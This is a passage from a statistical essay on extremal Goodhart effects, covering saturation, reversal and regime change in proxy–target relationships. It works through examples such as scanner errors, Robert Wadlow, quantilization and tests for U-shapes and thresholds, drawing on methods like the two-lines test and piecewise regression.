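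An earlier model by Denrell and Liu (2012) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. According to *A normative theory of luck*, exceptional success in this model tends to occur in exceptional circumstances, where success leads to more success and early luck can overwhelm merit. Greater success can therefore indicate lower merit. The article contrasts this with two older models in which merit probably only levels off among the most successful people. In the 1977 model, earlier competition has left only highly skilled people competing, and in the 1991 model, winning requires excessive risk.

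A simple example shows how the reversal happens. Half of a group of people succeed at a task 60% of the time, and the other half 40%. Each person makes ten attempts. For half the people at each skill level, the attempts are independent, and for the rest, every later attempt repeats the result of the first. Among those who succeed exactly nine times, 96% have the higher skill, since only independent attempts can produce that record. Among those who succeed all ten times, only 60% do, because almost all of them succeeded on the first attempt and had that result repeated. The pattern also reverses at the low end, where 40% of the people who never succeed have the higher skill, compared with 4% of those who succeed once.

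This reversal requires that luck can carry someone all the way to the top, and in real life it may not. *Decision making and problem solving in organizations* describes a study in which Liu and Tsay measured the success of academic publications by their citations and their merit by a survey of academics. The two measures diverged most among moderately successful publications, not the most successful ones. Liu and Tsay argue that prestige or a tight network can win a paper early attention, but weaker quality limits how far its citations can grow, so the highest recognition takes both quality and an early start. A survey is an imperfect measure of merit, because respondents may rate famous papers highly for being famous. Still, the study suggests that lasting luck can distort the middle of a ranking more than its top.

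### Is this a changed relationship after all?

The scanner example fits regressional Goodhart as well as it fits extremal Goodhart, because the only thing wrong with the top scores is the error in them. One could still object that the relationship is not constant in any useful sense, since a misread answer sheet is an unusual circumstance, which suggests extremal Goodhart.

The objection is correct that the slope and the spread change between a score of 4 and a score of 6, but the mechanism is constant. The same process gives one applicant a 6 and another a 2, and nobody's ability depends on their score. Only the mix of cases changes. If the applicants were sorted by the quality of their scans, each group would have a constant linear relationship between score and ability, with a slope of 1/2 in one group and 1/101 in the other. Within either group, a higher score always means higher expected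 ability, and the reversal appears only when the groups are pooled.

This sorting is not always possible. A t-distribution is identical to a normal distribution whose SD varies at random from case to case. The luck in the simulated industries could therefore be heavy-tailed everywhere, or ordinary luck in a mixture of calm and turbulent businesses, and the data on performance and skill would look exactly the same. Whether there is one regime or two is then a matter of description, unless other evidence, such as a fault log from the scanner, identifies the noisy cases.

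Prediction depends on the slope and the spread. An admissions officer with good records of many past applicants who scored 6 can read off their average ability of 0.34 without knowing about the scanner fault. To know how likely such an applicant is to be outstanding, the officer also needs the spread of ability at that score. The mechanism matters for prediction only when there are no such records and the officer has to decide whether to trust a line that fits the lower scores.

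The mechanism matters most for explaining the problem and deciding what to do about it. Since bad scans inflated the top scorers' results, the university can scan their sheets again. Suppose each scan has an independent 1% chance of a misreading. If an applicant's second scan also gives a 6, expected ability rises from 0.34 to 3.3, because two large errors that agree are much less likely than one. If the applicants had instead scored high by learning test tricks rather than the subject, a second scan would have confirmed the score, and the university would have learned nothing more about their ability.

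## Saturation, reversal and new regimes

The university could correct for its misread sheets because the fault lay in the scanner. A proxy can disappoint even when it is measured without error, because its relationship to the target changes at high values. As the proxy rises, the target may level off or start to fall, or a different mechanism may begin to determine the target.

In *saturation*, the target stops rising, or nearly stops, while the proxy goes on rising. One common formula is

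target = maximum × (1 − e^(−proxy/k)),

where k determines how quickly the curve levels off. Suppose a shop pushes leaflets through letterboxes chosen at random in a town of 10,000 households. The proxy is the number of leaflets delivered and the target is the number of households reached, so the maximum and k are both 10,000. The first 1,000 leaflets reach about 950 households. By the time the shop has delivered 30,000, about 9,500 households have one, and the next 1,000 leaflets reach fewer than 50 new ones. The curve climbs steeply, bends, and then runs almost flat just below 10,000.

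In *reversal*, the target rises to a peak and then falls, which gives an upside-down U. The simplest formula is

target = a × proxy − b × proxy²,

with its peak at a/(2b). Suppose a bus company carries 1,000 passengers a day minus 100 for every dollar of the fare. Its daily revenue is then 1,000 × fare − 100 × fare², which peaks at $2,500 when the fare is $5 and falls to nothing at $10.

In a *new regime*, a different mechanism links the proxy to the target beyond some threshold, so the formula has two parts. For a litre of water that starts at 20°C in an open pan at sea level,

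temperature = 20 + heat/4.19, up to 335 kilojoules of heat,
temperature = 100, beyond 335 kilojoules.

The graph rises in a straight line until the water starts to boil, then abruptly goes flat as further heat turns the water into steam.

Saturation and reversal describe the shape of a curve, and a new regime can cause either one, so the same curve can be an example of both saturation and a new regime. The water's temperature saturates because boiling takes over. The effect of the leaflets saturates without any new mechanism, since every leaflet goes to a random household.

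### Model insufficiency and change in regime

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of extremal Goodhart. In *model insufficiency*, one law holds throughout, but a simpler approximation fitted to the observed range fails outside it. In *change in regime*, the law itself changes beyond some threshold, so even a perfect description of the observed range fails there.

The bus company is an example of model insufficiency if it has only ever charged between $1 and $2. Revenue was $900 a day at the lower fare and $1,600 at the higher one, so a straight line through those points rises by $700 for each dollar added to the fare. At a fare of $8, the line predicts $5,800 a day, but the true figure is $1,600. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same mistake in machine learning, where a modeller leaves out the higher powers in a formula because they are small in the observed range. At a fare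 of $1, the squared term in the revenue formula subtracts a tenth of what the company would earn if nobody stopped riding, but at $8 it subtracts four fifths.

Their two examples of a change in regime concern wind. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. If a gauge cannot show more than 180 km/h, a reading of 180 covers every storm from that speed upward, so average damage at that reading is worse than the lower readings would suggest. A new regime can therefore push the target above the prediction as well as below it. The gauge goes wrong only in strong winds, whereas the university's scanner misread 1% of sheets whatever the applicant's ability.

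The other example is how wind speed changes with height. In the atmospheric boundary layer, which is often about a kilometre deep, friction with the ground slows the air. This friction weakens with height, so the wind generally strengthens. Above the layer, the ground has little effect, so a relationship learned from masts and towers no longer applies.

Better data from within the observed range can sometimes show that a model is inadequate. At a fare of $1.50, the bus company takes $1,275 a day, while the straight line predicts $1,250. If daily takings vary with an SD of $200, the company would need about 250 days at that fare to be reasonably sure the difference is real. But readings from the lowest 100 metres of the atmosphere, however precise, may reveal nothing about what happens at three kilometres.

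### Limits on what is possible

In Garrabrant's abstract example, the correlated cloud of points with a circular boundary, the observed range shows almost no sign that the relationship changes at extremes. Suppose the proxy and target each have an SD of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that only points within a distance of 5 from the centre are possible. The regression line predicts a target of 0.8 times the proxy, but the boundary limits the target to at most √(25 − proxy²).

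| Proxy | Target predicted by the line | Highest possible target | Average target inside the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.65 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The line crosses the boundary at a proxy value of 3.9, and its predictions beyond that are impossible. The average target peaks at a proxy value of about 3.65 and is already falling by 3.9.

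The boundary excludes only about one point in 5,000, so it barely affects the correlation. If we pick the point with the highest proxy value out of 10,000, its proxy value will typically be around 3.65, which is close to ideal. If we pick from 100 million, the proxy value will typically be about 4.5, but the expected target is only 2.0.

Limits like this arise whenever different good things compete for the same resources. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* analyses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several features and raising each one uses resources. In one example, total value is happiness plus beauty, and 2^happiness + 2^beauty can be at most 20. Suppose someone can measure only happiness and raises it as far as possible, starting from 3 of each. They can raise it to about 3.6 without reducing beauty, which takes the total from 6 to 6.6. At a happiness of 4,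 beauty can be at most 2, which brings the total back to 6. At the highest possible happiness, about 4.25, beauty is zero, so the total is also 4.25.

Each extra unit of happiness adds the same value throughout. Total value falls because each further unit uses up more of the resources that beauty needs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, in their model, fully maximizing the proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above that level, reducing it would free resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts.

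This does not guarantee that things end up worse than they began. Someone who starts with 2 of each has a total of 4 and still finishes with 4.25. For a real decline, Neth requires that some feature the proxy leaves out start above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum be worse than the starting point. A university department that maximizes its publication count might meet this condition if its papers now have some significance and no number of trivial papers could make up for losing it. The proof covers where the process ends but not how soon the decline begins.

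### Wadlow as a hard case

Robert Wadlow is the standard example of extremal failure, but it is unclear what kind of failure he represents. According to Guinness World Records' *Tallest man ever*, he was 2.72 m tall when last measured and weighed 223 kg at his heaviest. At nine, he could carry his father, who was 1.8 m tall and weighed 77 kg, up the stairs. He died at 22 from an infected blister after a badly fitted leg brace rubbed his ankle.

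One explanation is a single nonlinear law. If a body keeps its proportions as it grows, its weight increases with the cube of its height, but the cross-section of its bones increases only with the square. The load on each square centimetre of bone therefore rises in proportion to height. This *square–cube law* applies at every height, but a scout could ignore it among ordinary players because their heights differ so little. If this explanation is right, Wadlow is a case of model insufficiency.

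A rough calculation, which ignores joints, the heart and much else, makes it doubtful that size alone put Wadlow in braces. At 2.72 m, a man with the father's proportions would weigh 266 kg, and each square centimetre of his bones would carry 1.51 times the father's load. Wadlow weighed less, and if his bones were in proportion to his height, each square centimetre carried at most about 1.27 times the father's load. A man of the father's build would reach that load at 2.28 m (about 7 ft 6 in), the height of Tacko Fall. The law also doesn't explain why Wadlow had little feeling in his legs and feet.

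Another explanation is that the mix of healthy and unhealthy people changes at extreme heights. *Pituitary gigantism*, in which the pituitary gland causes excessive growth, is extremely rare. *Tall stature and gigantism in transition age* puts it at about eight new cases per million people a year, and notes that tall people whom doctors refer to a hormone specialist typically have no clear abnormality. But the disorder is common among record holders. Guinness World Records' *Robert Wadlow* mentions that Sultan Kösen, the tallest living man in 2017, had it too. The misread answer sheets were likewise rare overall but very common among the highest scores. Even if ability keeps rising with height among healthy people, average ability could fall among the tallest because so few of them are healthy.

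Height can still be useful to people with the disorder. *Acromegalic gigantism, physicians and body snatching. Past or present?* (de Herder, 2012) recounts the lives of six men who had it. Alexander Sizonenko, who was 2.41 m tall (7 ft 11 in), played professional basketball and represented the Soviet Union. Édouard Beaupré, who was 2.52 m tall, toured as a strongman and could lift a horse weighing 363 kg.

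Given these cases, a change in regime at a particular height is the least convincing explanation. Sizonenko was taller than any current NBA player and could still play, while a child with the disorder has it at ordinary heights before reaching extraordinary ones. A person's health seems to change the relationship more than their height does. Separating the effect of the disorder from that of size requires comparing people of the same height with and without it. That is possible at 7 ft but not at 8 ft 11 in, where there is no healthy person to compare with Wadlow. The most plausible account is that the disadvantages of size increased gradually with height and that illness caused most of the remaining loss of ability.

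A scout who knows only a player's height would make the same forecast under any of these explanations. If the scout could also see medical records, the forecasts would differ, because under the mixed-population explanation an extremely tall but healthy player is still likely to play well.

### What depends on units

Whether a curve flattens can depend on how people measure the proxy. A knockout tournament with 16 players has four rounds, one with 32 has five and one with 64 has six. The number of rounds rises more and more slowly when plotted against the number of players, but it forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of that number, because every doubling adds one round. Both plots are equally correct, but an organizer who adds players 16 at a time will see diminishing returns, while one who doubles the field each year will see a steady gain of one round.

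A logarithmic scale removes this flattening because the number of rounds has no ceiling. It would not remove the leaflets' saturation, because leaflets can reach at most 10,000 households however their number is rescaled. Rescaling the target, however, can hide this saturation. Every additional 1,000 leaflets cut the number of households still without one by about 10%, so the logarithm of that number falls in a straight line.

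Reversal is more robust. If a fare of $8 brings in less than a fare of $5, it still does after any rescaling of fares or revenue that preserves their order, such as measuring fares in cents or logarithms. Neth proves that the condition for decline also still holds after any rescaling of value that keeps better states ahead of worse ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's original condition can stop holding, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, and a rescaling can introduce such a limit.

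When the data are scattered, however, an order-preserving rescaling of the target can remove a reversal in the *average* target, though such a rescaling of the proxy cannot. Suppose that half the cases at one proxy value have a target of 1 and half have 100, while every case at a higher proxy value has 40. The average falls from 50.5 to 40, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale it rises from 1 to 1.6. A claim that the average falls at the top should therefore specify the target's scale, unless the whole distribution shifts downward.

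### When to stop

If the relationship is linear and constant with a positive slope, there is no reason to stop raising the proxy before the costs outweigh the gain. The possibility of a change provides a reason. Suppose that beyond the edge of the observed range, each unit of the proxy gains 1 with probability 0.8 and loses 5 with probability 0.2. The expected change is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 per unit,

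so one should stop at the edge, even though going on would probably have worked. With these stakes, it is worth continuing only if the probability of a loss is below one in six.

The answer can change if one unit can be tried before committing to the rest. Suppose ten more units are available, with an 80% chance that they all gain 1 each and a 20% chance that they all lose 5 each. Committing to all ten has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. Trying one, and continuing only if it gains, has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = +7.

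The test is useful only if the loss is bearable and shows up at once, and if the first unit is a good guide to the rest. If the danger starts at some unknown distance, a safe first unit is little evidence that the tenth will be safe. Neth considers a policy of pushing the proxy until the target starts to fall, and finds similar difficulties. The harm may be delayed, or the fall may have an unrelated cause. People also tend to use proxies because they cannot easily measure the target.

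### Choosing at random among the good options

*Quantilization* is a way to benefit from a proxy without going to its extreme. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for AI systems in 2015, but it applies to any choice among many options. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a source of options that are reasonably safe on average, such as the actions people usually take. It ranks the options by the proxy and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%.

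According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected hidden harm (harm that the proxy leaves out) from a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of picking from the whole base distribution. For the top 1%, it is at most 100 times. To see why, suppose options from the base distribution have an average hidden harm of c, and the quantilizer picks from the top fraction f. In the worst case, all the hidden harm is in that fraction, where it averages c/f.

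For example, suppose the proxy is normally distributed with an SD of 1, an option's true value is its proxy value minus a hidden cost, and the average hidden cost is 0.02. The options in the top 10% have an average proxy value of 1.76 and an average hidden cost of at most 0.2, so their average true value is at least 1.56. This guaranteed minimum is 1.66 for the top 5%, which is about the highest any cutoff gives. It falls to 0.67 for the top 1% and −16.6 for the top 0.1%. A more reliable proxy allows stricter selection, so if the average hidden cost were 0.002, the best choice would be a group somewhat smaller than the top 1%.

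In Garrabrant's bounded example, a random pick from the top 1% has an expected target value of about 2.1, regardless of the number of points. As that number grows, the expected target value of the highest-scoring point peaks at about 2.7 and then falls toward zero.

Picking at random from the top 1% protects against a relationship that changes at the extremes, but it lowers the expected target value if the relationship is constant. With a correlation of 0.5 and 10,000 candidates, the expected target value is +1.9 SD for the highest scorer and +1.3 SD for a random pick from the top 1%.

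How well quantilization protects against hidden errors also depends on the kind of error. According to *when to use quantilization*, it gives the best guarantee when options can be much worse than they look but not much better. If hidden losses are limited, taking the top option may give a better guarantee. If hidden effects can be unboundedly good or bad, the only safe choice is to pick from the base distribution without using the proxy, because even a mild preference for high scorers could pass over the options whose hidden benefits offset other options' harms.

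The guarantee also requires the base distribution to stay safe. The discussion under that essay gives the example of a school that picks a teacher at random from those whose pupils' test scores exceed a threshold. This works if only a few teachers get their results by teaching to the test, but not if they all do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average hidden harm. Choosing from a smaller top fraction will seem to improve results until it fails, perhaps suddenly. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated decisions. Two successive picks from the top 10% can make a harmful pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, and three picks can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely.

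### Is the difference only one of degree?

Hardly any real relationships are perfectly linear, and they can curve by any amount. One might therefore say that noise and curvature both weaken the link between proxy and target, and that a "changed" relationship is just one that has weakened a lot.

A noisy proxy with a constant slope can disappoint more than an accurate one that levels off. The two differ in whether the shortfall can be predicted from ordinary cases. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolation, which estimates values between known points, and extrapolation, which goes beyond them. The difference is partly a matter of degree, since a prediction just outside the observed range is usually safer than one far outside it.

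*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* takes nearly the opposite view, that the two are too different to share a name. Goodhart wrote about regularities that collapse. If taller players are still better on average even among the tallest, the regularity has not collapsed, and height is as good a measure there as elsewhere. On this view, the regressional shortfall is just the result of imperfect measurement.

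### Can a correct calculation handle both?

Another objection comes from decision theory. Someone who assigns the right probabilities to every possibility, including curves that bend and thresholds nobody has reached, can calculate the expected value of the target for each option and choose the highest. This calculation will shrink noisy scores and avoid dangerous extremes, so there is no need to ask whether the problem is noise or a changing relationship. The stopping rule above is one such calculation.

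Knowing how the errors arise can work very well against noise. *Embedded Agency* gives an example in which the target is normally distributed with an SD of 1 and the proxy is the target plus or minus 10, with equal odds. The correlation between them is only 0.1. But anyone who knows this error pattern can tell that a proxy value of 9 almost certainly comes from a target of −1, and a value of −8 from a target of 2, so the lower score is the better choice. They could learn the pattern from ordinary cases, because every case contains such an error.

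A sample that gives a precise estimate of the slope may provide little evidence about the extremes. Suppose someone draws 1,000 points from Garrabrant's cloud without knowing whether it has a boundary, and initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a circular one at a distance of 5. The sample will give an estimate of the slope, which is 0.8, with a standard error of only about 0.02. Most likely, no point will fall outside the circle, whether or not there is a boundary. Seeing none outside should therefore raise the probability of a boundary from 20% to only about 23%.

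Abram Demski makes the general argument in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Stuart Armstrong's claim that properly accounting for uncertainty would solve the problem. Demski asks whether estimates are *calibrated*, meaning that no systematic correction, up or down, would improve them. Experience can produce calibration where cases are plentiful, since a person who has often seen a score of +2 turn out to be worth +1 will learn to halve such scores. But experience cannot calibrate estimates for values that people have rarely or never seen. Those estimates depend on the *prior*, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data, and the usual guarantees require at least one hypothesis in the prior to be true. Demski doubts that anyone can ensure this, because the world is much more complicated than any set of hypotheses a person or machine can write down.

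Strong selection makes a flawed prior more dangerous. The *AISC team report* on the same question points out that the best-looking actions usually lie away from the regions with plenty of data. *Embedded Agency* adds that a search for the option with the highest expected value will favor options that look good under the prior, including those that look good only because the prior is wrong. Errors in the prior can therefore produce the winner's curse, just as measurement errors do.

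The objection is therefore correct about an ideal reasoner, who would treat both problems as parts of one calculation. Anyone else can estimate the size of the noise and the slope of the line from ordinary cases, but has to locate a threshold using other sources, such as the wind gauge's technical specifications, a doctor's knowledge of the pituitary gland, or a cautious trial beyond the observed range.

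## Telling the two apart in data

Extreme cases are scarce, but where some exist, their residuals can show whether the line that fits ordinary cases still holds.

### What each explanation predicts

If the relationship is linear and constant, residuals average zero in every range of the proxy. The tallest players may be less exceptional in skill than in height, but their average skill is still what the line predicts. If the relationship changes at the top, the residuals there become mostly negative when the target levels off or falls, and mostly positive when it starts to rise faster.

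Under either explanation, the top scorer on the proxy can fail to be the best case on the target, and the correlation can be weaker near the top, so neither observation is evidence for one explanation over the other. The calculations for the bivariate normal model showed that both happen under a constant relationship. The slope near the top is more informative, because under a constant relationship it is the same there as elsewhere.

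Drifting residuals show that the line doesn't fit the data, but they don't show why. For example, applicants who scored 6 on the badly scanned test had far less ability than the line predicted, even though the same process produced every score.

### Averaging residuals in bins

The simplest method is to fit a line to the ordinary cases, extend it to the extremes, and average the residuals within each bin (range) of the proxy. The average of n residuals has a *standard error* (the typical size of its chance variation) equal to the residual SD divided by √n. An average more than about two standard errors from zero suggests that the line does not fit in that bin.

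With a correlation of 0.5 and a random sample of 10,000 people, the top bins are nearly empty:

| Proxy | Expected number of people | Standard error of the average residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to +0.5 SD | 1,915 | 0.02 SD |
| +2 to +2.5 SD | 165 | 0.07 SD |
| +2.5 to +3 SD | 49 | 0.12 SD |
| +3 to +3.5 SD | 11 | 0.26 SD |
| Above +3.5 SD | 2 | 0.6 SD |

The average in the top bin would have to miss the line by more than 1 SD to look unusual. Anyone who checks 20 bins should expect about one to look unusual by chance. And if the line is fitted to data that include the extreme cases, they tilt it toward themselves and make the gap look smaller.

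The choice of bins can also matter. *Challenges in defining thresholds for health effects* describes a study of German porcelain workers, 40 of whom had silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing silica dust. Grouping the workers by exposure suggested a threshold for both average and cumulative exposure. A later analysis fitted a threshold model to the same data and found a threshold for average exposure but none for cumulative exposure.

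### Adding a squared term

Researchers can avoid bins by fitting a curve to all the data:

target = a + b × proxy + c × proxy².

If c differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the relationship is curved. A relationship that only levels off is also curved, so a negative c and a peak within the observed range do not establish that the target reverses, although many researchers conclude that it does.

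For example, suppose the shop in the leaflet campaign records how many households it has reached at evenly spaced points from 0 to 30,000 leaflets. The best-fitting curve with a squared term peaks at about 25,600 leaflets. At 30,000, the curve is falling by about 114 households per 1,000 leaflets, while the true number of households reached is still rising by about 50.

*With or Without U?* (Lind and Mehlum, 2007) proposed a stricter test for an upside-down U, in which the fitted curve must rise significantly at the lowest observed proxy value and fall significantly at the highest. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to requiring the 90% confidence interval for the peak to lie inside the observed range.

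They applied the test to 232 observations from 29 countries to see whether inequality rises and then falls as countries get richer. The squared term was 2.89 standard errors from zero, but the downward slope at the highest income was only 1.85. That slope was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.03), so the evidence for a reversal was weaker than the squared term suggested. The estimated peak was at an income of about $5,400 per person, with an interval from $1,700 to $14,500.

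With enough data, this test would still find a reversal in the leaflet campaign, because the fitted curve falls significantly at the end. Simonsohn (2017) objects in *Two-lines* that the test is valid only if the true relationship is quadratic, which researchers have no reason to assume. A logarithmic curve never falls, yet under realistic conditions the test can classify it as an upside-down U every time. Lind and Mehlum allow other formulas, such as one with 1/proxy in place of the square, but the researcher has to choose the right one in advance.

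*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) shows how such a false downturn arises. A study of 188 employees had concluded that supervisors rated moderate users of AI as the most creative. The fitted curve peaked at 4.5 on a seven-point scale of AI use. But 38% of the employees scored between 1 and 2, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. A quadratic curve cannot rise steeply and then stay flat, so fitting the light users well forced it down among the heavy users. When Simonsohn excluded everyone who scored below 2, the downturn disappeared, even though the data still included all the heavy users.

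### Two lines instead of a curve

Simonsohn's alternative, published in *Two Lines* (2018), fits one straight line to the low proxy values and another to the high ones. RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, lists the steps:

1. Fit a flexible smooth curve and find its highest point away from the ends.
2. Starting from that point, choose a breakpoint by a procedure Simonsohn calls "Robin Hood", which strengthens the line with weaker evidence at the expense of the other.
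3. Fit a line on each side of the breakpoint.
4. Conclude that there is an upside-down U only if the first line rises, the second falls, and both slopes are statistically significant.

The test doesn't require the true relationship to consist of two lines, because each slope only estimates the average slope on its side of the breakpoint. The lines should not be forced to meet there, because the data on one side would then affect the slope on the other, which can produce many false reversals. In the leaflet campaign, both lines would rise, so the test would correctly find no reversal.

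A reader, Yair Heller, found a case where the test produced about 20% false positives because the data were noisier on one side than on the other. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that do not assume equal noise throughout.

A study had reported that National Basketball Association teams with more top players win more games, but only up to a point. Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn contacted the researchers, who offered to run an early version of the two-lines test on their own data (*Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, 2014). The second line fell significantly in the basketball data (p = 0.026) but not in the soccer data (p = 0.53). The soccer result is only weak evidence against a reversal, because this version split the data at the peak of a quadratic curve. Simonsohn later found that, of the breakpoint methods he compared, this one was the most likely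 to miss a real reversal.

Fitting two lines does not detect saturation, because the second line never falls when the target levels off. It can also miss a reversal that starts at proxy scores so high that few cases lie beyond them.

Komarova and Hidalgo (2019), in *Testing nonparametric shape restrictions*, avoid both fixed formulas and straight lines. They build a flexible curve from short polynomial pieces and test whether it has a certain shape, such as never falling. Rejecting the hypothesis that the curve never falls is evidence that the relationship reverses somewhere. To test for a U shape, however, the researcher must first know or estimate the turning point.

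### Searching for a threshold

For a new regime, the natural model is *piecewise regression*, which allows the line to change at a threshold c. In a version equivalent to the one in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook,

target = a + b × proxy, up to c,
target = a + b × proxy + j + k × (proxy − c), beyond c.

Here j is the jump at the threshold and k is the change in slope. If j is zero, the two lines meet in a *kink*. The temperature of the heated water has a kink at 335 kilojoules, where the slope drops to zero.

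If the threshold c is unknown, the usual approach is to fit the model at many values of c and keep the value that gives the smallest sum of squared residuals. The resulting model nearly always fits at least a little better than a single line, even when the true relationship is straight.

Vanhove (2014), in *Calibrating p-values in 'flexible' piecewise regression models*, measured the problem using data on the age at which people began learning a second language and their eventual proficiency. He simulated 10,000 data sets with a straight relationship and searched each one for the best breakpoint between ages 5 and 19. He found a significant bend in 13.5% of them, at a significance level that should give 5% false positives. Simulations like these can also correct the p-value. In one real data set, the search produced a p-value of 0.047, but 9.8% of the simulated data sets gave a value at least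 as low, so the corrected p-value was 0.098.

In *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, Hansen (2015) made a similar correction when studying whether high government debt slows economic growth. In 218 years of American data, growth rose slightly with debt up to 44% of GDP and fell beyond that. But the corrected p-value for this kink was 0.15, and the 90% interval for its location ran from 31% to 70%, the highest threshold Hansen tried. Only seven years had debt of 80% or more. Hansen called the test inconclusive because in simulations it missed a kink of the estimated size about 30% of the time.

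The estimated threshold also depends on whether the model allows a jump. If the true relationship has a kink but no jump, and the model allows a jump, the error in the estimated threshold shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, according to Hidalgo, Lee and Seo (2017) in *Robust Inference for Threshold Regression Models*. Halving the error then takes eight times as much data, compared with four times if the model rules out a jump. They offer a method that gives valid confidence intervals in both cases. In *Connecting the dots*, Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026) found that ruling out a jump moved the best-fitting threshold in data on income and well-being from $200,000 to $500,000.

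### The bottom, middle and top of the target

All these methods estimate the average target. *Quantile regression* instead estimates chosen points of the target's distribution, such as the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) explains that the median line minimizes the sum of the absolute residuals, and the other lines minimize a weighted sum. For the 90th percentile, a point above the line counts nine times as much as a point equally far below it, which pushes the line up until about 90% of points lie below it.

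If the relationship is linear and constant, all these lines are straight and parallel. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, the 10th and 90th percentile lines are 1.1 SD below and above the median line at every proxy value.

In the example of the misread answer sheets, the average hides a widening spread in ability. Between scores of 3 and 5, average ability barely changes, from 1.48 to 1.53, but the 90th percentile rises from 2.4 to 3.2 and the 10th falls from about 0.6 to −0.6. Among applicants whose sheets were scanned properly, ability still rises with score, but a growing share of misread sheets pulls down the bottom of the distribution.

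Percentile lines can spread apart even when the mechanism stays the same, as they do for the commuter who waits for two buses. Each line can also describe different people at different proxy values, so a flat 10th percentile line does not mean that any individual would stop benefiting from a higher proxy value.

### Measurements that create or hide a change

Even a well-chosen test can give the wrong answer if the measurements distort the relationship. A *ceiling effect* occurs when many cases reach the highest value a measure can record, so further improvement doesn't show up. Suppose a university's entrance scores correlate at 0.5 with student performance, but the university records only whether students pass, and students pass if their performance is above −1 SD. The pass rate is 50% among students with entrance scores of −2 SD, 88% at the average, 96% at +1 SD and 99% at +2 SD. This levelling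 off looks like saturation, although expected performance rises by the same amount with each extra SD of entrance score.

A cluster of cases at the highest possible value is a warning sign, and a harder test would remove the problem. Vanhove's language test had a maximum score of 204, so he lowered any higher simulated score to 204. This gave the straight-line relationships he simulated for comparison the same ceiling as the real data.

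Errors in the proxy can also hide a real threshold. In *A simulation-based assessment of the ability to detect thresholds in chronic risk* (2022), Glasgow, Ramkrishnan and Smith, who work for the consulting firm NERA, simulated 2 million men in 100 cities. Fine-particle air pollution raised the men's risk of death by 1% for each microgram per cubic metre above 8.5, and had no effect below that level. They then added random errors to each city's measured pollution. When the errors had a standard deviation of 1 microgram, a model with the correct threshold clearly beat a model without one in 99 of 100 runs. This fell to 71 runs with a standard deviation of 2, and to 37 with a standard deviation of 4.

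Such errors make some cities above the threshold appear to be below it, and vice versa. Average risk therefore starts to rise below the threshold, and the curve bends gradually instead of sharply. This threshold was in the middle of the data, but the same would happen to a threshold at the top.

Another type of error, *Berkson error*, occurs when a city's average exposure is right but individual residents' exposures vary around it. Near a threshold, this variation rounds off the corner of the curve, because a city slightly below the threshold on average has residents who are above it. Glasgow and colleagues regard Berkson error as harmless to the curve's shape, and their view holds for a straight line. Differences in people's sensitivity can also round off the corner, and *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* notes that a population's curve can look straight even if every person has a threshold.

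Researchers dispute how often measurement errors hide thresholds in practice. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* quotes researchers who argue that flexible curves can reveal thresholds despite extreme measurement error. In the simulations by Glasgow and colleagues, such curves showed the threshold clearly without error, but with large errors, many individual curves showed no sign of it and some bent the wrong way.

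Whether the rounding matters depends on the purpose. Someone choosing cases by their measured values needs the rounded curve, because it gives the average target for each measured value. A regulator who wants to know what pollution level is safe needs the curve for true exposure.

A few unusual cases at the extreme can also make a relationship appear to reverse. Suppose basketball skill rises with height in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.5, among 1,000 healthy men. Add three men with a growth disorder who are 6 SD taller than average and, because of their illness, 2 SD below average in skill. In a typical sample, a fitted curve with a squared term then peaks at a height of about +2.6 SD, and the squared term is about seven standard errors from zero. The two-lines test would probably find a reversal as well. A plot of the data would show that the apparent reversal depends entirely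 on those three men.

Large samples do not always solve this. *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error* compared people above and below various cut-offs in a simulated population of a million. At extreme cut-offs, the estimated effect swung up and down, even though more than 750 exposed people above the highest cut-off had the outcome.

### How many extreme cases it takes

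Suppose the line is already known from ordinary cases, and the question is whether people beyond +3 SD on the proxy fall below it. The number of such people needed is

n = ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / d)²,

where σ is the residual SD and d is the average drop to be detected. The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value of z₂ sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a drop that is really there, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%.

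With a correlation of 0.5, σ is 0.866. To detect a drop of 0.5 SD,

n = (2.80 × 0.866 / 0.5)² ≈ 24.

In a normal distribution, 0.135% of people lie beyond +3 SD, so finding 24 of them by random sampling takes a sample of about 18,000 (24 / 0.00135). Beyond +4 SD, it takes about 760,000.

A drop of 0.5 SD is large, about what one would see beyond +3 SD on the proxy if the target stopped rising at +2.3 SD. Detecting a drop half that size takes four times as many people, or about 70,000, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the drop.

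The line can be estimated from the data. With a sample of 18,000, its error at +3.3 SD would be only about 0.02 SD, provided the relationship among ordinary cases is straight.

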